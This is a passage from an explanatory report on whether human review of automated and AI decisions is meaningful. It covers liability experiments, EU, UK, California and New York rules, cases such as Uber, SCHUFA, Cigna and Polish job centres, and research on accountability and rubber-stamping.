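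The driver was partly at fault. Investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. A person in a moral crumple zone may well have done something wrong, but she takes blame that also belongs to others. Uber had given her the dull job of watching a system that rarely required her to intervene, and had removed a safeguard that might have helped when she stopped watching.

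According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), blame often falls on the nearest operator because her failure to step in is the most obvious cause to observers. She may also be the easiest person to sue, which can make her a "liability sink".

The way organisations define a malfunction can also leave only a human to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* quotes Elish's argument that, in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised. That left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. A reviewer of AI decisions could be blamed in the same way. If a supplier advertises that its AI is wrong 5% of the time, any single error counts as normal performance, so the reviewer's failure to catch it looks like the only thing that went wrong.

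*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility in military teams, describes two ways operators end up in this position. Some know what is happening but feel they have no control over it, and others don't know what is happening. A better display might help the second group, but it wouldn't give the first group any control. The study also warns that operators who take the blame for a wider failure may suffer moral injury, a lasting harm to their sense of being decent people.

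### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

A reviewer who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong may face harsher judgement than one who had no AI at all. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain:

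| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's case was helped only a little when the AI had also missed the bleed, and half of the jurors still found against him. It was hurt much more when the AI had caught the bleed. Jurors were more forgiving if they were told how often the AI wrongly gave an all-clear. When both had missed the bleed, a third of the jurors who were told this found against him, compared with half of those who weren't.

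These judgements give radiologists a reason to agree with an AI they think is wrong. Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that a spot the AI has flagged is harmless. If she dismisses it, she has nearly a 4% chance of losing a lawsuit, assuming every missed bleed leads to one. If she goes along with the AI, 19 out of 20 such patients will get care they don't need, but few are likely to sue. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that this caution puts patients through extra tests and anxiety.

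Jurors also consider how the radiologist reached her conclusion. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the warning, and 52.9% when she had also read it beforehand without the AI. Her conclusion and the harm to the patient were the same in both cases, so jurors were giving her credit for the extra reading. The study does not show that reading a scan twice catches more bleeds.

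Going along with an AI can help a doctor even when the AI was wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 Americans to judge a doctor who gave a cancer patient either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended one of the two, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added Germans, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts that they appoint. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7:

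| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Americans, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

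In 2020, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points to the doctor's rating, whichever dose she gave. In 2023, it added only 0.42, about two thirds less, though Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern held. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Among German laypeople, the AI's agreement added 0.30 points for the standard dose and almost nothing for the nonstandard one.

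All of these participants judged short written cases on their own. Real jurors hear from opposing experts and discuss the case, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The ratings also measure only how people judge a doctor after something has gone wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident that the AI's advice will harm her patient may still reduce her risk of a lawsuit by rejecting it, because she may prevent the harm.

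### What decides whether ambiguity protects a reviewer

Uncertainty about who made a decision tends to protect a reviewer until someone investigates. A benefits officer who approved a false finding of fraud can tell herself that the computer had already decided, and her manager has no reason to disagree. If the claimant wins an appeal or a newspaper reports his case, her employer has to explain what happened. Her signature is then the most visible sign of human involvement, and the same uncertainty makes it hard to prove that others were at fault.

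When a decision turns out to be wrong, how much the reviewer is blamed depends partly on whether she followed the AI. If she did, she can point to its recommendation, although many people will still blame her for not catching the error. If she overrode a correct recommendation, the AI's advice becomes evidence against her.

Whether people blame the reviewer also depends on what she can prove about her working conditions. Records might show that she had 15 seconds per case, that she could not open the claimant's file, or that the AI often made this kind of mistake. Her employer and the AI's supplier usually hold those records, and both may prefer to blame her. If they withhold the records, people may blame her for an error she had no real chance to catch. Full records could also hurt her case if they show that she had the time, the file and the authority to reject the finding, but approved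 it without looking.

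## What the law counts as human involvement and how organisations claim it

Some laws apply strict rules to a decision only if a machine makes it alone, or nearly alone. An organisation can avoid those rules by adding a human reviewer, and a nominal review costs far less than a real one. Suppose a lender's software rejects 10,000 applicants a month. The lender can say that a person approved every rejection whether an employee spends five seconds or ten minutes on each. Five seconds each adds up to about 14 hours a month, while ten minutes each adds up to nearly 1,700 hours, which is full-time work for about ten people.

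Whether five seconds is enough depends on what the law counts as human involvement, and on whether anyone asks for evidence of it.

### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that there are three exceptions, which cover contracts, legal obligations and consent. A company that relies on an exception must still protect the person affected, and two of the three explicitly require it to let that person contest the decision with a human.

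A human can therefore be involved before or after the decision takes effect. If a reviewer contributes meaningfully beforehand, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the decision is automated but falls under an exception, someone may have to reconsider it afterwards. A nominal review can deprive a rejected applicant of both, because nobody examines his case beforehand and the lender can claim that Article 22 gives him no right to have a person examine it afterwards.

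In guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018, European regulators warned companies that they could not escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirmed that meaningful human intervention takes a decision outside Article 22, and said that the intervention must be more than symbolic. It added that time pressure or an unclear system, for example, can hinder a reviewer.

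Public agencies have the same incentive as companies. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government on software that picks out people for closer checks, for example to decide whose benefit claim an officer should inspect. It said an agency may use such software without a specific law authorising it, as long as a person meaningfully assesses each case before the selection has any consequences. The agency must also investigate the risk of discrimination in advance and reassess it periodically.

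The government welcomed the conclusion. In a response published by the Dutch Senate, ministers said they no longer planned a separate inventory of these systems and would rely on existing work for a national register of algorithms. The promise of a human assessment thus removed the need for a specific law and, in the ministers' view, for a separate inventory. If officers then accept whatever the software selects, the people selected are protected by neither a real human assessment nor a specific law.

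### When a score decides the outcome

Two organisations can also share a decision so that neither is responsible for automating it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied the score, while the bank made the decision.

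The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), this is true even if a human makes the final decision.

The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, but not from SCHUFA, which does.

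The judgment shifts the focus from who acted last to what determined the outcome. A German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. On Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility, a loan officer who always follows the score contributes nothing to the decision. But the EU's court set no numerical threshold, and frequent agreement doesn't prove that a review is nominal. To tell whether a loan officer is careful, a court has to find out what she does with a case before she agrees with the score.

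### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

A Dutch court tried to establish this in a case against Uber. Several drivers had lost access to the app after Uber accused them of fraud, and they argued that software alone had made the decision. Uber replied that its operational risk team made the decision after receiving a signal from the software. The first court accepted this in 2021 because the drivers had not contested Uber's account, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

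On appeal, Uber described the review in more detail. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output. As described, this would have met most definitions of meaningful review.

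In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its human review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Turner, 2023). The review team worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers. According to another summary of the case, WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures showing how often the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then based its decision on that conversation.

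The court examined four drivers' cases separately. It held that the decisions about three were solely automated, but that the decision about the fourth was not, because Uber had interviewed him before removing him. BDK Advokati reports that Uber's account of the interview was undisputed, and that the court considered this enough to make actual human involvement plausible.

The two courts reached different results largely because they required different evidence. The first accepted that a team existed and made the decisions, while the second expected Uber to show what the team had contributed. An interview is decent evidence of a contribution, since a driver can raise facts that the software doesn't have. It isn't conclusive, because the interviewer may have made up her mind beforehand. A reviewer can also study a file carefully without calling anyone, but if she leaves no record of doing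 so, a court can't distinguish her from a colleague who approved the decision without studying the file.

The judgment also entitled the three drivers to information about how Uber had reached the decisions. Uber had tried to withhold this information as a trade secret, and it did not fully comply with the judgment. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling in October 2023, with penalty payments of €584,000.

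### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, so no court has yet made a final ruling.

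The regulator imposed this fine because it found no human review at all, rather than a weak one. CNIL, France's data protection authority, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent removals for low customer ratings. It does not cover permanent removals for fraud, which the team in Kraków handled, so the fine doesn't settle whether a review like theirs is good enough.

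Uber disputes part of the finding. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals of any kind. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* also reports Uber's argument that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Those deactivations are only part of the case, which covers several years and also includes fraud suspensions and the failure to inform drivers.

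The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. Because €825 million would pay for a great many reviewers, the fine gives other companies a strong reason to add a human, but less reason to make sure that person examines anything. The 2023 judgment gives them more reason to ensure that the reviewer does, although it cost Uber far less.

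In a 2025 consultation, the regulator argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. The duty to use that authority is unusual, because most rules require only that the reviewer could have objected.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. PPC Land reports that the new version would set out the conditions in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Companies would have less reason to falsely claim human review, because those that met the conditions would not need it. More people would also receive decisions that no human had reviewed.

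### What laws ask of the reviewer

Unlike Article 22, the EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit and public benefits, and requires human oversight of them. Adding a reviewer doesn't normally take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act makes exceptions for systems that have little influence on a decision. One covers software that looks for unusual patterns in past human decisions, provided it isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without "proper human review". The developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, so there is still some incentive to claim human review.

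Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

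The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that the AI made mistakes and still became more confident in its wrong answers. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second reviewer helps most if she doesn't know what the first decided, but the article doesn't specify whether she may be told.

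California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, contain the most specific definition of human involvement. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, a human in significant decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A human counts as involved only if she meets a three-part test:

- She knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
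- She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer meets the test, the business doesn't have to tell people in advance about the technology, explain its logic or let them opt out. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that substantially helped a human decide. The regulator removed that wording in 2025, which made the definition of human involvement much more important, because meeting it now exempts a business from duties that might still have applied under the draft.

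The second part of the test is the most valuable because a reviewer who confirms a rejection in five seconds may understand the score and have the power to ignore it, but she hasn't analysed anything else. However, the test doesn't specify how long the analysis must take, and a reviewer paid by the number of cases she closes can pass it. A separate statute, SB 947, will apply from 1 July 2027 to California employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

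The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define the phrase, but requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can add detail through regulations. Mills & Reeve describe the UK's rules as more permissive than the EU's, because a company can now automate many decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests. It must tell people about such decisions and let them obtain a human review.

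| Rule | What the reviewer must know or consider | Authority to change the outcome | Enough time | Her motives | Proof that she catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the regulators' guidelines | All relevant data | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits, and automation bias | Required | Only "support" | Not mentioned | Not required |
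| California privacy regulations | The output and other relevant information | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these rules deal fairly well with causal power and epistemic access but barely address fitting intentions. None of them stops an employer from paying a reviewer for quick approvals or making her justify only her overrides, and none requires an organisation to measure the share of errors she catches. The AI Act requires developers to assess what oversight their system needs, and some users to describe how they will carry it out, but an organisation can easily write that description without doing the review.

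Colorado originally tried to avoid giving companies an incentive to add a human reviewer just to escape the law. Its AI Act of 2024 applied to any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning one that helped to make the decision and could alter its outcome. Adding a reviewer did not exempt a company, because a system can influence a decision even when a human signs off on it. The state has since rewritten the act in SB 26-189.

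### Reviews measured in seconds and overrides

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the ProPublica journalists Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. Its software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and sent doctors the claims that didn't match. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They could sign off a batch of rejections without opening a patient's file.

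At that speed, 300,000 rejections take only 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna responded that the software was a simple sorting tool for paying doctors faster, and that nobody lost care because patients had already been treated, though those patients could still be billed. The speed doesn't prove that the rejections were wrong, and some mismatches may have been obvious, but a doctor who hasn't opened a patient's file can't use it to correct an error. Cigna's doctors had the knowledge and authority that California's test requires, and would have failed only its analysis requirement.

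Clerks in Polish job centres had more room for judgement but seldom used it. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a questionnaire, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, the group rated furthest from finding work, qualified for very little. A clerk could change the profile if she thought it was wrong. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks had done so in only 0.58% of cases.

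That is fewer than six changes per thousand people. If the system put even 5% of them in the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most 12% of its errors, and fewer if some of their changes were mistakes. Nobody knows the true error rate, so the low number of changes doesn't prove the review was nominal. Clerks also carried out the interviews, and some may have adjusted an answer to get the profile they wanted. The figure would not include those adjustments. But Panoptykon's explanations suggest the review was weak, because clerks had little time, worried about how their supervisors would react to a change, and tended to see the computer's result as objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

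An employer can also discourage overrides directly. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need to stay in a rehabilitation facility. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is a margin of under five hours for a 20-day stay. UnitedHealth said that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and used the tool only as a guide. Staff may well have been formally allowed to depart from the prediction, but they would have risked missing their performance targets if they did.

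The three cases need different remedies. Polish clerks might have made more changes with more time and less fear of their supervisors. NaviHealth employees would still have had a reason to follow the prediction, however much time they had. Under Cigna's batch process, even a doctor who wanted to carry out a real review could not have done so.

### Employers who judge whether the rules apply

New York City lets employers initially decide whether its law on hiring software covers them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

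The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a human's judgement. An employer can therefore escape the law by deciding that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several. It doesn't have to publish that decision or show that recruiters ever hire someone with a low score.

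For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs were exempt. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, and the title refers to that uncertainty.

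The city's enforcement did little to reduce it. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency also relied heavily on complaints, which it rarely received, and candidates who don't know that software scored them have no reason to complain.

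### Green's case against requiring human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such laws can do harm even when organisations follow them. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that a human be able to override the machine, and others required meaningful human involvement.

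His first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies require, and that training and explanations have not consistently solved this. Policymakers who call for "meaningful" oversight recognise part of the problem, but they still assume that people could correct the algorithm under a suitable arrangement.

The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it creates a false sense of security. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, so the requirement helps legitimise a tool that the agency might otherwise have to abandon. When the tool then harms someone, the front-line official becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame and drawing attention away from the agency that bought the tool and the company that built it.

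Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its planned oversight would work. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, whereas under current laws a person harmed by a decision often has to show that the review failed.

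The Polish scheme had already sorted large numbers of people by the time Panoptykon discovered how rarely clerks changed a profile. Under Green's proposal, the ministry would have had to test beforehand whether clerks noticed and corrected wrong profiles, using methods like those in the section on testing a review.

His empirical argument is strong for the kinds of task he discusses, but the results with cardiologists and default judgments show that it does not hold everywhere. Those results don't count against the proposal itself, because an agency with such evidence could meet its requirements. A more practical difficulty is that a small town may be unable to afford a proper trial, and might go on using an all-human process that is slower and less accurate. If only algorithms have to be tested, a poor human process can stay in use because nobody has measured it.

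Another reply is that review is worth having even if it catches few errors, because it gives people someone to appeal to. A driver who has lost his income can explain to a person that he took a detour because the road was closed, even if the automated system has no field for that explanation. Crootof and colleagues include respect for the dignity of the person affected among their reasons for involving a human, and that reason applies however many errors the reviewer catches. Michigan's unemployment agency also shows how bad things can get when accused people have no effective way to reach anyone.

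This is a good argument for letting people contest a decision, but a much weaker one for having a reviewer approve decisions beforehand. The Kraków team never spoke to three of the four drivers, and Uber told all four that its decision was final. A patient whose claim Cigna rejected in 1.2 seconds could not explain anything to the doctor who signed the rejection. In cases like these, the people affected can't appeal to the reviewer because they don't know who she is and have no way to contact her.

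An appeal also helps only those who use it. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal rejections of one kind of test. The Dutch regulator found in 2026 that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. If a system wrongly rejects 1,000 people and 5% of them appeal, a reviewer who corrects every error in those appeals helps 50 people, and the other 950 remain wrongly rejected.

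Green's proposal is compatible with a right of appeal. Evidence gathered beforehand shows how often review fails across many cases, while an appeal lets a person seek to correct a failure in their own case. Appeals can also provide evidence about the first review if the agency records how often it reverses decisions that a human had approved. A high reversal rate would suggest that the first reviewers missed many errors, although people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A low number of appeals would show very little, since people may not have known they could appeal.

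## Making the reviewer answerable for the decision

The law barely addresses a reviewer's motives, so an employer that wants her to examine cases has to give her a reason to do it. One way is to make her accountable, meaning she expects to have to justify her decisions to someone whose opinion matters to her. This can make her more careful, but it can also make her look for the answer that is easiest to defend, which is often the AI's.

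### When people think harder

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of experiments. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and how people reached a decision than about a particular result.

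An earlier experiment shows why the timing and the audience matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation. People wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating their position. The researchers scored those thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of an issue people saw and how well they connected them.

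| Whom people expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly improved people's thinking only when they didn't know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position. People who knew the audience's views before taking a position shifted their opinions towards those views. Those who had already taken a position thought in simpler terms when they were accountable, because they looked for reasons they had been right.

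All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves, but that was not enough. They also had to think before committing themselves. If a form asks a benefits officer for her reasons after she has clicked "approve", she may therefore just defend the approval.

These were political opinions with no right answer, and complex thinking does not always lead to a better decision. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, also points out that people outside the laboratory usually know who will judge them, such as a manager. If a reviewer knows that her manager wants fewer payouts, accountability may make her more likely to refuse claims. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led participants to emphasise information that was acceptable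 to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

### Accountability and automation bias

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. In a computerised flight simulation, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not accountable, and performed better overall. The improvement came when participants had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, so an employer that mainly asks reviewers to account for their speed should not expect the same benefit.

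Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Requiring the pilots to explain themselves to a researcher had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives. Those who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

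Wilkins tried to create accountability without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The evidence is weak because the study used eleven measures on only 40 people.

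### Three ways to divide responsibility with an AI

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu ran a randomised trial of how doctors respond to being told who is responsible for a diagnosis. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups.

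Physicians in three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between them and the AI's developers. The statement gave the physician all of the responsibility in the full responsibility group and split it equally with the developers in the equal responsibility group. In the third group, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, the system also reminded the physician of her accountability when she and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such instructions.

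Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, from a question bank for China's medical licensing exam. She gave her own diagnosis and rated her confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses matched, she went on to the next case. If they differed, she saw a prompt repeating her group's arrangement and could then change her diagnosis.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in points (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
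|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, though the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Sharing responsibility equally may have made physicians less accurate (p = 0.07), and it clearly worsened the match between their confidence and their accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians may have left some of the thinking to the AI, but did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The dynamic group did significantly better than each other group on both measures.

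Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses at about the same rates, and more often than physicians in the other two groups. Yet one of these groups was the least accurate of the four and the other was the most accurate. They must have differed in which advice they accepted, but the paper doesn't report how often the AI was right, so readers can't calculate a detection rate or a false override rate from it.

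The confidence scores are also puzzling. Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and her accuracy on a case, which is either 0 or 1. The dynamic group got 28% of its diagnoses wrong. For the gap to average 0.040, the group's average confidence in its wrong answers would have to be below 2 out of 7, even if its members were completely certain of all their right ones. More probably, Liu and Wu compared average confidence with average accuracy. A small gap would then show that physicians knew roughly how often they were right, but not that they knew which diagnoses were wrong.

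The trial had no group that was prompted to look again without any mention of responsibility, and such a prompt might have worked just as well. Physicians never saw the reminder when they and the AI made the same mistake, so it can't help with errors they share. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start to ignore the reminders over time. The cases were imaginary, and no one faced any consequences for a wrong diagnosis. Liu and Wu registered their plan before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The equal group sizes are odd, because the simple randomisation they describe would put exactly 24 people in every group only about once in a thousand attempts. The platform may have used quotas that the paper doesn't mention.

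Dynamic responsibility is therefore promising, but only one small trial supports it. The result for full responsibility is less surprising, because doctors already know they are answerable for their diagnoses.

### Why agreeing can be the safest choice

Even a reviewer who is accountable for every decision has a reason to approve outputs she thinks are wrong if her employer punishes wrong overrides more severely than wrong approvals.

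Let p be the probability, in her judgement, that the AI is wrong about a case. If she approves, she expects a penalty of p × A, where A is the penalty for a wrong approval. If she overrides, she expects (1 − p) × W, where W is the penalty for a wrong override, plus k, the cost of any extra paperwork. She is better off overriding only if

p > (W + k) / (W + A)

With equal penalties and no paperwork, the threshold is 50%, so she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose the penalty for a wrong override is 100 units, because she ignored a system her employer paid for, while the penalty for a wrong approval is only 20, because everyone accepts that the computer misled her. The threshold rises to 83%. If she is 70% sure that the AI is wrong, her average penalty is 14 units for approving and 30 for overriding. She therefore approves, and lets an error through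 in seven out of ten such cases.

Paperwork makes this worse. If she also has to spend 5 units of effort justifying an override, the threshold rises to 87.5%. If the justification takes 25 units, the threshold exceeds 100%, so she is better off approving even when she is certain that the AI is wrong, because she loses only 20 units for a bad approval.

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to prioritise immigration cases. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on training manuals for the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons if they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button, without explaining why. Disagreeing therefore took more work, though the manuals can't show how often officials accepted recommendations they doubted. The Home Office said that a caseworker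 considered every recommendation on its merits.

*Bias in the Loop* found that even a little extra work can affect how well people review AI suggestions. Participants who had to type in the correct value when they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Participants' existing attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else, and sceptics caught errors more reliably.

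Employers do have a reason to make overrides harder, because many overrides are mistakes. In a study of bail decisions, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The reviewer described earlier corrects 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 4% of its correct outputs. If having to write reasons for overrides lowered those figures to 40% and 1%, total errors per 1,000 cases would fall from 58 to about 40 for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, but rise from 112 to 128 for one that is wrong 20% of the time. Demanding reasons only for overrides can therefore improve decisions when the AI is very accurate and worsen them when it is often wrong.

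An employer could reduce the imbalance by asking reviewers to give reasons for approvals as well, perhaps only for a random sample so that they don't have to write thousands. This would encourage careful thought only if the employer told reviewers about the sampling before they decided.

### When the recommendation changes what the reviewer wants

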